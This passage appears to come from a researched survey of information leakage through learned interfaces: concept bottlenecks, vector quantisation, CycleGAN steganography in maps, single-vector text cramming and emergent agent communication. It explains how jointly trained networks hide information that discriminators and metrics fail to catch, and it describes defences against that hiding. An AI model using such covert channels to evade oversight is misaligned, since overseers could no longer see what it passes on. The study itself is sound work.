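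Longer codes of this kind, known as Hamming codes, carry more bits per wrong value. A block of 15 values can carry 4 bits with at most one wrong value, a block of 31 can carry 5, and a block of 63 can carry 6. The three blocks fit into 112 attributes and together carry 15 bits, enough for the serial number of any photograph in the bird collection. At most three attributes per photograph are wrong, an error rate of at most 2.7%, which is below the 3.1% of Koh and colleagues' joint model.

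Beyond what the true labels contain, a single hard pattern can carry at most as much information as the entropy of its errors. At an average error rate of 3%, this limit is 0.19 bits per unit, or 22 bits for all 112 units, and with no errors it is zero. Concept accuracy therefore limits leakage in a hard interface, although it is a poor measure of leakage in a soft one.

Training may not find such a code, because the longer codes depend on whether a count over dozens of values is odd or even, and networks are slow to learn such functions. Only joint training rewards g for sending a message. A jointly trained hard model with imperfect concepts also has room for one, so it may develop a code, though probably a cruder one.

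### What the impurity scores detect

In Almudévar and colleagues' MPI3D test, the two models that passed only yes-or-no values named the shape far less accurately than the soft bottleneck. Both models predicted the concepts perfectly, so the rounded values contained no errors that could leak information. One model was autoregressive, and the other was a stochastic variant, which *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* describes as a faster way to model dependence between concepts.

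The autoregressive model's real-valued numbers still contained the information just before rounding. They removed 28.2% of the uncertainty about horizontal position and 8.7% of the uncertainty about vertical position, compared with 28.1% and 7.4% in the soft bottleneck. Rounding stops the information from reaching the answer but does not remove it from the earlier representation.

Later measurements seem to conflict with this. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about training penalties against leakage, reports that jointly trained hard models are almost as impure as soft ones. It measures impurity with two scores from *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023).

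The oracle impurity score starts from a table with one row per unit and one column per concept. Each entry is the AUC of a small network trained to predict that concept's true label from that unit alone. A second table does the same with the true concepts in place of the units, because real concepts often predict each other. With k concepts, the score is

OIS = (2/k) × √(sum of the squared differences between the two tables).

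The score ranges from 0 to 1, and is 0 when each unit predicts the concepts exactly as well as its true label would. In Mahinpei and colleagues' example with three independent signs, each unit predicted the other two with an AUC of about 0.65 instead of 0.5. These six differences of 0.15 give a score of about 0.24.

The niche impurity score measures information about a concept that is spread over several units. For each concept, it removes the units most correlated with that concept and measures how well the remaining units together predict it, using AUC. The score is the average AUC over all concepts and over a range of cut-offs for "most correlated". A score of 0.5 means the remaining units predict the concepts no better than chance. Unlike the oracle score, the niche score doesn't subtract a baseline for true concepts that predict each other, so a score above 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean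 there is leakage.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested both scores on artificial values for five mildly correlated concepts. The "pure" values were random numbers below 0.05 for "no" and above 0.95 for "yes". In the "impure" version, they divided each range into 16 slices, and the choice of slice encoded the other four concepts. The oracle score rose from 4.7% to 22.6% and the niche score from 66.3% to 72.4%, while several standard measures of disentanglement barely changed. Every impure value identified all five concepts exactly, so a perfect decoder would have given an oracle score of about 75%, but the small networks failed to decode most of this information because it was encoded in the third decimal place.

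Both scores test only for labelled concepts. Horizontal position on MPI3D has no label, so a unit could encode it and still receive a perfect score, provided position didn't help to predict the concepts. In practice, leakage of labelled concepts and leakage of unlabelled factors often occur together. Almudévar and colleagues found that the oracle score ranked designs similarly to their direct measure of task-related nuisances, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.90 on five datasets. But *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) describes models that were clean by both scores even though their concept predictions responded to changes in unrelated parts of the image. Both scores are based on a unit's predictions for unaltered images, so they don't measure how it responds when an image is altered.

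On the birds, Galliamov and colleagues give oracle scores of 4.3% for the jointly trained hard model, 4.7% for the soft joint model and 3.8% for the independent hard model, with spreads of about half a point. The niche scores are 65.0%, 66.3% and 65.2%. These numbers are weak evidence about hard interfaces, because one appendix says the hard models passed only discrete values, while another says every model in the experiments passed non-binary ones. The soft joint model's scores and spreads (4.69 ± 0.43 and 66.25 ± 2.31) are identical to those that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues published for their artificial pure values. The autoregressive model has the same six scores on the animals as on the birds, which suggests a copying error.

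If the scores do describe real-valued numbers, Almudévar and colleagues' measurements before rounding would predict a near-tie between hard and soft models, and there is no conflict. To test a hard interface, a researcher has to measure the values that f receives.

### Vector quantisation

A yes-or-no unit chooses from a codebook with two entries. A larger codebook allows richer messages, but their number is still finite. In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) used a method called vector quantisation to train such a codebook together with an encoder, which compresses an image or sound, and a decoder, which reconstructs it.

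Suppose the codebook has four entries: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The encoder turns part of an image into (0.9, 0.2). The quantiser picks the nearest entry, (1, 0), and passes it to the decoder. An encoder output of (0.8, 0.1) would produce the same message, so the exact values are lost. The message holds 2 bits because the decoder receives only the choice of one entry out of four. It would still hold 2 bits if each entry were a vector of 500 numbers.

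This choice makes training awkward. A tiny change in the encoder's output usually leaves the nearest entry unchanged, so the reconstruction error gives the encoder no direction in which to improve. Van den Oord and colleagues work around this by calculating how the error changes with the decoder's input and applying the same correction to the encoder's output, as if the quantiser were not there. Training minimises the sum

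−log p(x|e) + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²,

where x is the input, z the encoder's output, e the chosen entry, and sg marks a value that the term treats as fixed. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second moves the entry towards the encoder's output, so that each entry comes to summarise a cluster of outputs, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains. The third keeps the encoder's output close to its entry. They set β to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2 worked about equally well.

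Another, softer method starts with a continuous approximation and gradually hardens it into a choice. When the model was trained from scratch this way, the decoder always learned to invert the approximation, and no quantisation took place. As with soft concepts, the model relied on real numbers for as long as they were available.

For colour photographs of 128 by 128 pixels, the encoder produced a 32 by 32 grid of codes, each from a codebook of 512 entries. One code holds log₂ 512 = 9 bits, so the grid holds 1,024 × 9 = 9,216 bits. The original image takes 128 × 128 × 3 × 8 = 393,216 bits, about 43 times as many, but the reconstructions looked only slightly blurrier. The interface still holds far more than a label needs. It could carry the name of a bird species more than a thousand times, or about 200 words of plain text.

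Van den Oord and colleagues compressed each frame from a 3D game environment into three codes totaling 27 bits, less than a single 32-bit number. The reconstructions kept much of the room's layout, textures and nearby walls. The decoder had learned what such rooms look like and generated the fine detail, so it needed the codes only to select among plausible scenes.

### What a learned code stands for

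As with symbols that cooperating agents invent, nobody assigns meanings to these codes in advance, but researchers can look for meanings afterwards. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a model to represent speech with 25 codes per second, each one of 128 possible codes, for a capacity of 175 bits per second. They matched each code to the phoneme (a basic speech sound) that most often accompanied it. The model had never received phoneme labels, but the matched phoneme was correct 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for random codes.

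The codes clearly track speech sounds, but a dictionary built this way is wrong about half the time. Some of what the dictionary doesn't capture may be noise, and some may be information about other properties of the recording. Van den Oord and colleagues point out that the encoder and decoder could make a code's meaning depend on the codes before it, in which case a dictionary of single codes would miss part of the message.

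In another speech experiment, the decoder received the speaker's identity separately. Switching the identity produced the same words in a different voice. Because the decoder already had the speaker's identity, encoding the voice as well would have done little to reduce the training loss. But the result was judged by listening, and a decoder that takes the voice from the supplied identity may not use traces of the original speaker that remain in the codes. Training a separate model to recognise speakers from the codes alone would be a more direct test.

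## Image translation that hides a photograph in a map

CycleGAN, a method for turning one kind of picture into another, passes its information through a picture that people can understand at a glance, unlike a learned speech code. When researchers trained it to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, the maps looked normal but carried a faint record of details from the photographs that maps don't show.

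### A round trip through a map

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) presents CycleGAN, a method for translating between two kinds of picture without matching pairs. To translate between photographs and maps, it needs only a separate collection of each. One generator network, F, turns a photograph x into a map F(x), and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. Two discriminator networks, one for maps and one for photographs, learn to tell real pictures from generated ones. Each generator learns to produce pictures that the corresponding discriminator classifies as real.

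The discriminators check only whether a picture looks real. A generator that answered every photograph with a convincing map of somewhere else would satisfy them. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a cycle-consistency loss, which penalises any difference between a picture and the result of translating it there and back:

‖G(F(x)) − x‖₁ + ‖F(G(y)) − y‖₁,

where y is a real map and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences between pixel values. They gave this term ten times the weight of the discriminator terms. If roads and houses have to survive the round trip, the reasoning goes, F must draw them in the right places.

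But an ordinary map doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct a photograph exactly, as the loss requires. Many photographs, with different roof colours and trees in different places, correspond to the same map, so G could at best produce a typical photograph of such a place from the map alone. The loss can reach zero only if F and G are exact inverses, which Zhu and colleagues assumed they should be. They also described the model as a pair of autoencoders (networks that reproduce their input after passing it through an intermediate form), each with a translated picture as the intermediate form. In the cycle that starts from a photograph, the map is the interface, and only the discriminator keeps it looking like a map.

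The map in this interface shows less detail than a photograph but can hold as many bits. At the size Zhu and colleagues used, 256 by 256 pixels, a colour image of either kind takes about 1.57 million bits. Each colour value has eight binary digits, and changing only the last two shifts the value by at most 3 levels out of 256, which is hard to see. Across the whole map, those two digits can hold an uncompressed colour photograph of half the width and height.

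### Dots on a blank roof

In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (steganography is hiding a message inside something that looks innocent), Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained the model on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. They then gave it a photograph of a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The map it produced showed the roof as solid grey, yet the photograph it reconstructed from that map had the same dots in the same places. A generator can invent plausible roof details, but it could not guess this exact pattern. It could not have memorised the photograph either, because the photograph was not in its training data, so the information had to come through the map. The same thing happened with nearly every photograph they tried, and with models trained on other kinds of pictures.

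The researchers located the hidden information by amplifying the contrast around each pixel. This revealed a fine texture in regions of the generated map that had looked empty. A real map treated the same way did not have this texture.

To learn what kind of signal this was, they added random noise z to the map and measured how much the reconstruction changed, ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖₁, averaged over 50 photographs. The change was already close to its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of 3/256, about 3 levels of brightness. Smoother noise, correlated over about two pixels or more, barely changed the reconstruction. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed it. So G got most of its information about the photograph from faint differences between neighbouring pixels, and much less from the roads and blocks that a person sees.

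*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour, describes the hidden signal as a "full-resolution blueprint" of the photograph. This claim is stronger than the evidence supports, because Chu and colleagues did not measure how many bits the signal carried. G may have filled in much of the texture itself, as van den Oord and colleagues' decoder did with game scenes.

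### Two added trees

Chu and colleagues also tested how the hidden code combines separate facts. They edited a tree onto a grass field in one photograph, then made a second version with the tree in a different place. Each edit changed the generated map slightly. They added both changes to the map of the original photograph and passed the result to G. The output showed both trees and no unexpected marks, although F had never received a photograph with both.

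Their explanation is that the changes were small enough for G to respond to them almost linearly:

G(F(x) + Δ′ + Δ″) ≈ G(F(x)) + dG·Δ′ + dG·Δ″,

where dG describes how G's output responds to small changes near this particular map. As a check, they scaled a change up and down, and the output changed roughly in proportion.

Δ′ encodes a tree in one map, but the same code does not work reliably in others. When the researchers added it to the map of an entirely different place, G did not always draw a tree and sometimes produced visual errors. The change also spread far across the map from the spot where the tree stood, although G could still draw the tree when the researchers removed the distant part.

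### How sender and receiver adapt to each other

F acts as a sender and G as a receiver, and training adjusts both to reduce the same reconstruction error. Suppose two roofs differ by 40 levels of brightness in the photographs but by only 2 levels in F's maps. G can restore the difference by amplifying it 20 times. If the discriminator then improves and training shrinks the difference in the map to 1 level, G can still restore it by amplifying 40 times. Each adjustment to one network makes the matching adjustment to the other more useful. The code is fragile because G amplifies noise along with the signal. In this example, amplifying 20 times would turn an error of 3 levels into one of 60.

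Chu and colleagues compared this process to an adversarial attack, in which someone makes tiny changes to an input to force a network to give a chosen output. To run such an attack themselves, they started from an arbitrary map and repeatedly adjusted its pixels to bring G's output closer to a photograph they had picked. They could make G produce virtually any photograph from virtually any map, and the altered map looked the same as the original. An ordinary attack targets a fixed network, but here training also changed G, and the attack needed smaller and smaller changes to the map as training went on. Chu and colleagues concluded that G was learning in a way that made the attack easier.

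That measurement is indirect, since it tracks the changes found by the researchers' attack, not the signal that F adds. G might also have become more sensitive by learning to draw sharper detail. Still, the trend is what one would expect if the two networks were adapting to each other, as the two halves of a jointly trained concept bottleneck can.

The discriminator is poorly equipped to stop the generator from hiding the photograph in the map. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) point out in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* that it is never given a real and a generated map of the same place, so it has to recognise the hidden signal without a clean copy for comparison.

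### Good reconstructions from wrong translations

The cycle-consistency loss was supposed to make translations accurate, but it is less effective when the network hides information in them. Bashkirova and colleagues trained CycleGAN to convert frames from a driving game into diagrams that colour each region by type, such as road, car or building. In one case, the diagram labelled a car as part building and part tree, yet the reconstruction contained a perfect car, so the loss was low despite the wrong translation.

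To detect such cases, they replaced every colour in the generated map with the nearest colour that real maps use, then measured how much worse the reconstruction became. This is much like rounding soft concepts to yes or no. On aerial photographs, the error rose by 21.8 points for the standard model, by 12.3 for a model trained with random noise added to its maps, and by 7.5 for one with an extra discriminator trained to tell which was fake when given the original photograph and its reconstruction. A low score doesn't prove that a model hides nothing, because reconstructions that are already poor can't get much worse. In the driving-game test, two other translation methods scored better than the standard CycleGAN on this measure but produced much less accurate diagrams.

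Chu and colleagues had suggested that blocking the hidden signal might force the model to learn more meaningful translations. The gains in this study were small. The share of correctly coloured map regions, averaged over types of region, rose from 23.3% to 24.2% with noise and to 24.1% with the extra discriminator. A model trained on matching pairs reached 30.1%, so most of the translation errors on this task must have had other causes.

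Bashkirova and colleagues also found signs of hiding when the model had little information to hide. They translated pictures of one computer-generated actor into pictures of another in the same pose, with the same lighting and background, so each picture had one correct counterpart. The standard model's reconstructions were about six times as sensitive to noise as those of the model trained with noise. Sensitivity alone is weak evidence of a hidden message, but it suggests that removing the mismatch between the two kinds of picture may not be enough to prevent hiding.

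### Filtering out fine detail

Since the signal consists of fine detail, an obvious remedy is to remove that detail before the receiver sees the picture. *Focus on Content not Noise* (Utz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) tried this on microscope images of cell nuclei. The researchers wanted artificial images with known outlines to train a program that finds nuclei in real images. They drew masks of random ellipses, and a CycleGAN used one generator to turn each mask into a microscope image and a second to turn the image back into a mask. In a severe case, the image showed only one nucleus, but the second generator recovered almost the entire mask. A program trained on that image and its original mask would learn to mark nuclei that aren't there.

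Their filter uses the discrete cosine transform, which represents an image as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad gradients to pixel-sized ripples. The filter removes the highest 50% of frequencies and converts the rest back into an image. The researchers filtered only the images used for the cycle-consistency loss, so the discriminators still received the full image.

They then trained the same nucleus-finding program on the output of each version and tested it on real images. Precision is the share of detected nuclei that are real, recall is the share of real nuclei detected, and F1 combines the two. The score in the last column requires a closer match between the detected and real outlines.

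| Treatment of generated pictures | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, stricter match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.3% | 63.7% | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| Frequency filter | 94.0% | 61.1% | 74.0% | 67.4% |
| Denoising network | 92.3% | 62.8% | 74.7% | 62.4% |
| Random noise | 87.0% | 39.8% | 50.3% | 44.5% |

The filter nearly eliminated false detections and reduced recall only slightly. The denoising network, trained separately to clean up noisy pictures, did about as well on the looser match but still let some hidden information through. Results with random noise varied enormously over three runs. On a second, more uniform set of images, where less information was hidden, the filter raised F1 only from 92.1% to 94.1%.

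Even with the filter, the first translation produced images that differed from their masks, so Utz and colleagues had to use the recovered masks as labels. The filter also removes real fine detail, such as bright spots inside nuclei, but this matters little here because an outline can be recovered without them.

A frequency filter also doesn't set a limit in bits. The remaining coefficients are real numbers, and a faint signal could move into the broader patterns. Chu and colleagues' G largely ignored smooth noise, but they had trained it with the high frequencies available. Utz and colleagues saw no hiding in their filtered pictures, but results were different in face editing. Gao, Wei and colleagues tried blurring, which also removes high frequencies, in *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021), and found that their generator still used a shortcut to satisfy the loss. Flipping,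 rotating and recolouring the pictures between the two steps did not stop the hiding either. Adding noise reduced it but left the faces without fine detail. Filtering may have worked better for nucleus masks because they have no such detail to recover, while a face editor has to reproduce wrinkles and moles.

### Asking for less, or sending the detail openly

Another way to reduce the pressure is to not require a perfect reconstruction. *Quality Metric Guided Portrait Line Drawing Generation from Unpaired Training Data* (2022) describes a model that turns photographs into line drawings. The reconstructed photograph has to match the original only in its edges, and a further penalty forces the information embedded in the drawing to be visible. Comparing only edges is a weaker check because it ignores errors in skin tone or shading.

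Chu and colleagues proposed still requiring that the photograph be recoverable from the map, but giving the map a fourth channel, in addition to red, green and blue, to carry whatever the map can't show. *Augmented CycleGAN* (Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2018) applies a version of this idea to photographs of shoes and drawings of their edges. An extra network takes both the photograph and the drawing and writes what the drawing lacks, such as colour, into a separate code. Reconstructions from this model degraded less when the researchers added noise to the drawing, which suggests that less of the information was hidden there. A comparison model without the extra network received random codes instead. It hid the colour in the drawing, and when it worked from its own drawings it produced the same shoe whatever the code was.

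An open channel can also take information that belongs in the picture. In *DSA-CycleGAN*, Nisar, Feuerhake and Lampert (2026) tested the extra channel on images of kidney tissue. Laboratories dye tissue with different stains, and CycleGAN can translate these images into the one stain on which a program was trained to find the kidney's filtering units. With chemically similar stains, the extra channel raised the program's F1 score from 0.852 to 0.867. With stains that mark only particular cells, where hiding is worse and the channel should have helped most, the score fell from 0.695 to 0.652. Nisar and colleagues think that biological features shared by both stains went into the extra channel instead of the translated picture. Adding noise during training improved results for both kinds of stain, but less for the dissimilar ones.

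Gao and colleagues sent the fine detail of the original face directly to the last layers of the generator and added a discriminator that checks only fine detail. The edited faces kept their wrinkles without a hidden code. This method suits face editing because the edited picture is supposed to contain those details, but it would not suit turning a photograph into a map, which is supposed to leave the photograph's fine detail out.

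*StegoGAN* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) aims to control what information passes through the open channel, so that the model doesn't invent features when it draws a map from a photograph. The model learns a mask that marks features with no counterpart in the other kind of picture, such as place names on a map. In the cycle that starts from a map, those features go straight to the generator that rebuilds the map, while noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 disrupts any copy hidden in the photograph. In a test on brain scans of healthy people, the share of pixels falsely showing a tumour dropped from 21.9 to 1.1 per 10,000.

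This control depends on a penalty that keeps the mask small. Without the penalty, the model could send everything through the open channel, and the quality of the generated maps fell sharply. Designers have to tune the penalty for each task, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what has no counterpart is partly subjective. Even with the penalty, on French maps where the mask should have marked only place names, it covered 81% of the names' area, but only 26% of what it marked was text.

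## A single vector that stores a long text

A single vector of a few thousand numbers is a much smaller interface than CycleGAN's maps. Researchers have found that one such vector can make a language model reproduce more than a thousand words.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores a vector, called an embedding, for every token in its vocabulary, and it replaces each input token with that token's embedding. From these vectors it computes a probability for every possible next token. The same calculation works with vectors that are not the embedding of any token, so researchers can feed in any vector they like.

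### Searching for the vector

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) placed one adjustable vector in front of a text and kept the model's parameters fixed. They started the vector at random values. They then measured the probability that the model assigned to each token of the text, given the vector and the preceding tokens, and adjusted the vector slightly to raise those probabilities. They repeated these two steps up to 5,000 times for each text, which took 10 to 20 minutes on the larger models. To recover the text, they gave the model only the vector and let it generate.

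The experiments covered 14 models with between 130 million and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The texts were passages from old books, fan fiction published after the models had been trained, and strings of random words. A length counted as stored if the model predicted more than 99% of the tokens correctly. The largest model, Llama-3.1-8B, reached 1,568 tokens on both books and fan fiction, so its result on books did not depend on having memorised them in training. It reached 792 tokens on random words.

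The vector had 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 8,192 bytes, which is more than the roughly 6,500 bytes the text would take up as an ordinary file. The result is still surprising because the model normally uses a vector of that size for one token.

### Precision times dimension

A vector of d numbers with b bits each can take at most 2^(d×b) different values, so it can carry at most d × b bits. For Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model whose vectors have 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, the limit is 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, and picking one of them without context takes log₂ 128,256 ≈ 16.97 bits. The vector can therefore hold at most 32,768 / 16.97 ≈ 1,931 such tokens, and the model stored 512. Llama-3.1-8B has the same vocabulary and a vector twice as long, so its limit is about 3,862 tokens, and the most it stored was 1,568.

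The limit in bits holds for any text and any receiver, but the limit in tokens assumes that every token is equally likely. English is much more predictable than that. A receiver that can predict most of a text needs only enough information to correct its errors, so 32,768 bits could in principle store far more than 1,931 tokens of ordinary prose.

The ceiling depends on the precision of the numbers as much as on how many there are. Rounding the 2,048 numbers to 4 bits each would lower it to 8,192 bits, the same as keeping only 512 of them at full precision.

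### Predictable text takes less room

Cross-entropy was a better predictor of whether a text would fit in the vector than length, which was a poor one. A text's cross-entropy is the sum of −log₂ p over its tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of one half adds 1 bit, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand adds about 10.

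Kuratov and colleagues calculated this total without the vector and again with it. They called the difference the information gain:

C = H(without the vector) − H(with the vector).

For each model, the vector could remove up to a roughly constant number of bits from a text's cross-entropy. If the text's cross-entropy was below that maximum, the model could reproduce the text perfectly. Otherwise, the vector removed about the maximum and the rest remained as uncertainty. The maximum for Llama-3.1-8B was about 4,866 bits, enough for some 4,900 tokens with a cross-entropy of 1 bit each, or 490 tokens with 10 bits each.

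| Model | Numbers in the vector | Tokens, books | Tokens, random words | Bits gained, books | Bits gained, random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 | 396 | 501 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 | 793 | 1,108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

Llama-3.1-8B stored half as many tokens of random words as of book text, but nearly as many bits. The Pythia models were an exception and gained clearly more bits on random words than on books. The record, 4,866 bits, is about 7% of the 65,536 bits that the vector could hold.

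Capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors. With 16 vectors, Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens, 14 times as many as with one. This is consistent with a theoretical result in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) that the number of input-output pairs a model can memorise through adjustable input vectors grows at most linearly with the number of vectors.

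### Adding one token at a time

A vector that meets the 99% accuracy threshold may still fail to reproduce its text when the model generates freely. Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy by giving the model the true preceding tokens at every step, even after a mistake. In free generation, the model's own output becomes its input, so one early error can lead to errors in everything that follows. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) found that the remaining errors fell mostly on the first two tokens. Their own vectors for 1,568-token texts on Llama-3.1-8B had an average accuracy above 99%, but in free generation only 0.4% to 40% of tokens matched the text, depending on the set of runs.

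Their alternative starts with the first token of the text and adjusts the vector until the model predicts it. They then add one token at a time, continuing from the same vector until the model predicts every token so far. The search ends when a new token does not fit within 1,000 adjustments, or after 10,000 adjustments in total. The model therefore predicts every token of an accepted passage correctly when it receives the true preceding tokens. On 50 book passages, Llama-3.1-8B stored 1,438 tokens on average, so most of the original result holds under the stricter standard.

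Tokens with higher surprisal in bits tended to need more adjustments, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.59 across four models. This supports the cross-entropy account, although correlations of this size leave much of the variation in difficulty unexplained.

Even vectors that scored perfectly when the model checked the whole text at once recovered only about 70% of it when the model generated the text freely, token by token. The two procedures add up long sums in a different order, which changes the last digits of the results and flipped some close choices between tokens. Requiring the right token to win by a clear margin raised recovery to 97% for Llama-3.1-8B, but reduced the average length of the stored text to 1,251 tokens.

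The measured capacities are lower bounds, because a failed search doesn't prove that no suitable vector exists. With larger adjustments and a longer search, Pythia-1.4B stored 430 tokens, compared with 160 in the earlier study. SmolLM2-1.7B went from 335 tokens to 957 when Tarasov and colleagues adjusted its vector indirectly, through 256 intermediate numbers. A guarantee about an interface therefore has to use the upper limit, precision times dimension, rather than the amount a particular search stored.

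### How the receiver limits capacity

Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B take vectors of the same size, but Llama gained more than twice as many bits from them. To test how much the result depends on the model receiving the vector, Tarasov and colleagues cut models down to their first few layers, the successive stages of calculation. They briefly retrained each shortened model to repair the damage, froze it, and ran the same search. Qwen3-8B stored 119 tokens with one layer, 180 with two, 304 with four, 625 with eight, and 774 with all 36. The vector's size, and therefore the maximum number of bits it could hold, was the same throughout.

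SmolLM2-1.7B is one exception to the trend. It stored 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all 24, perhaps because the full model didn't get the extra training. The researchers also conclude that capacity rises with a model's width (the size of its vectors). Among eight-layer SmolLM2 models, capacity rose from 42 to 429 tokens as width rose from 576 to 2,048. A wider model also receives a larger vector, so this comparison changes both the interface and the receiver. However, capacity grew tenfold while the ceiling grew less than fourfold.

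Much of this storage doesn't require knowledge of language. When Tarasov and colleagues replaced all the layers of SmolLM2-1.7B with random values, a vector could still make it produce 148 tokens of a given text. The information gain was 4,396 bits, or about 30 bits per token, although 17 bits are enough to identify any token even in Llama's larger vocabulary. The random network's own predictions were worse than uniform guessing, and information gain also counts the bits needed to correct those predictions, so it is a poor way to compare receivers when some predict badly.

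Capacity also depends on how the receiver reads the vector. *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (Mezentsev and Oseledets, 2025) showed that frozen models can output a whole text in one forward pass from two vectors, with the second repeated to fill the remaining positions. Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens this way. On natural text, models typically recovered about half as much information as when generating token by token, and sometimes only a fifth.

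### Stored information and usable information

An interface stores information if some procedure can recover it. The information is usable by a receiver only if that receiver can apply it to its own task, so formal definitions of usable information specify which receivers are allowed.

A model can reproduce a passage perfectly from a vector and still make much poorer use of the vector than of the text. Tarasov and colleagues tested crammed vectors on HellaSwag, in which a model chooses the most plausible of four endings to a passage. SmolLM2-1.7B chose correctly 52% of the time when it read the passage as text, but only 35% of the time when it received just a vector from which it could reproduce the passage perfectly. Guessing would give 25%. Adding the vector to the text also lowered accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 61.9% to 40.8% when the vector was placed before the passage.

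On MMLU, a set of exam questions, the same model's accuracy fell from 63% to zero when one vector replaced the entire prompt, including the question, and none of its answers were readable. But the search had chosen this vector to make the model output the prompt, so the model may have been reciting the question instead of answering it. A random vector lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point, but the model evidently still had the questions as text in that test, so the two results are not fully comparable.

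In a further experiment, the researchers traced the drop in HellaSwag accuracy to the early layers. When they blocked the first several layers from reading the vector, accuracy returned to normal, but the model could no longer reproduce the text. Blocking the late layers had little effect on either. The vector seems to work by overriding the model's normal processing, which would explain why the model can reproduce the text but cannot reason from it.

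A different training objective might make the stored text more usable. Tarasov and colleagues added a term that pulls the model's internal values towards those it has when it reads the real text. A language model then judged how well the text generated from each vector continued the original passage. It rated 12 of the 16 continuations as relevant, only two more than without the added term. The term did not change how well the original text was restored.

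### What ordinary training puts in a vector

Finding the vector for each text took a separate search with full access to the receiver. *Memory Tokens* (2025) describes a similar method that also repeats the optimisation for every new text. The results show that vectors holding long texts exist, but not that a network trained on many texts would learn to produce them.

In *CoRoVA*, Cherniuk, Sushko and colleagues (2025) tried to train a small network to do this, using crammed vectors as training targets. The network could memorise a small set of them but learned no general rule. One reason is that searches from different random starts can produce very different vectors for the same text. Kuratov and colleagues found that points on the straight line between two such vectors did not reproduce the text perfectly, and Cherniuk and colleagues found that a small change to a vector often produced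 a completely different text. Mezentsev and Oseledets found vectors with a more regular structure, in which curved paths connect different solutions for the same text, but did not train an encoder to produce them.

Training a sender and receiver together avoids the need to imitate crammed vectors. In *ReconSpan*, Li (2026) first trained a decoder on 7 billion tokens of text, then trained it jointly with an encoder on another 3 billion. The encoder compresses a passage into 1,024 numbers, and the decoder reconstructs it backwards from the last token. The decoder recovered between 6 and 11 tokens on average before its first mistake, whether the passage had 8 tokens or 256. Kuratov and colleagues had stored 96 tokens in a vector of the same size, but with a larger model as the receiver. At 16 bits per number, 11 tokens use about 1% of the vector's maximum capacity, not counting any vaguer information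 it holds about the rest of the passage.

Li also trained a separate language model, the reader, to take sequences of these vectors directly as input. It identified the topic of a news story 74% of the time, about as well as a model reading the text. But it predicted the exact last word of a passage only 10% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a model given the text that the decoder had reconstructed from the vectors. The comparison is slightly uneven, because each of the decoder's vectors encoded one chunk of text in isolation, while the reader's vectors also reflected everything before the chunk. Training the reader on the last-word task doubled its score to 20%, so its vectors contained some of the missing information, which it had not previously learned to use.

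## Agents that give symbols their own meanings

Researchers who study emergent communication train two neural networks, called agents, to cooperate on a task using a set of initially meaningless symbols. Training rewards the agents only for completing the task, so a symbol's meaning comes entirely from how the agents use it. The interface often carries only one symbol per round. It is one of the narrowest interfaces anyone has studied, but researchers have still misjudged what information it carried.

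### The referential game

The usual task is a referential game, in which a sender must tell a receiver which of several objects is the target. It descends from the signalling games that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. Researchers now also use it to study models that handle both pictures and text, as in *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026).

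*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) uses photographs of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars. In each round, the sender receives two photographs of different kinds of object, with the target always first, and picks one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver gets this symbol and the same two photographs in random order, and has to point to the target. Both agents score 1 if the receiver is right and 0 if it is wrong. The agents receive each photograph as a vector produced by an existing image classifier, not as raw pixels.

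After training, the receiver found the target in 99% to 100% of test games. To learn what the symbols meant, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the kinds of object by the symbol the sender used most often for them. They compared these groups with 20 human categories, such as weapons and mammals. The purity of a grouping is the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. One sender used 58 of its 100 symbols, and its groups had a purity of 46%, 27 points above chance. A simpler design used only two symbols even when it had 100, and these seemed to separate living from non-living things, though with many errors. The researchers saw this as tentative evidence that the symbols matched human intuitions.

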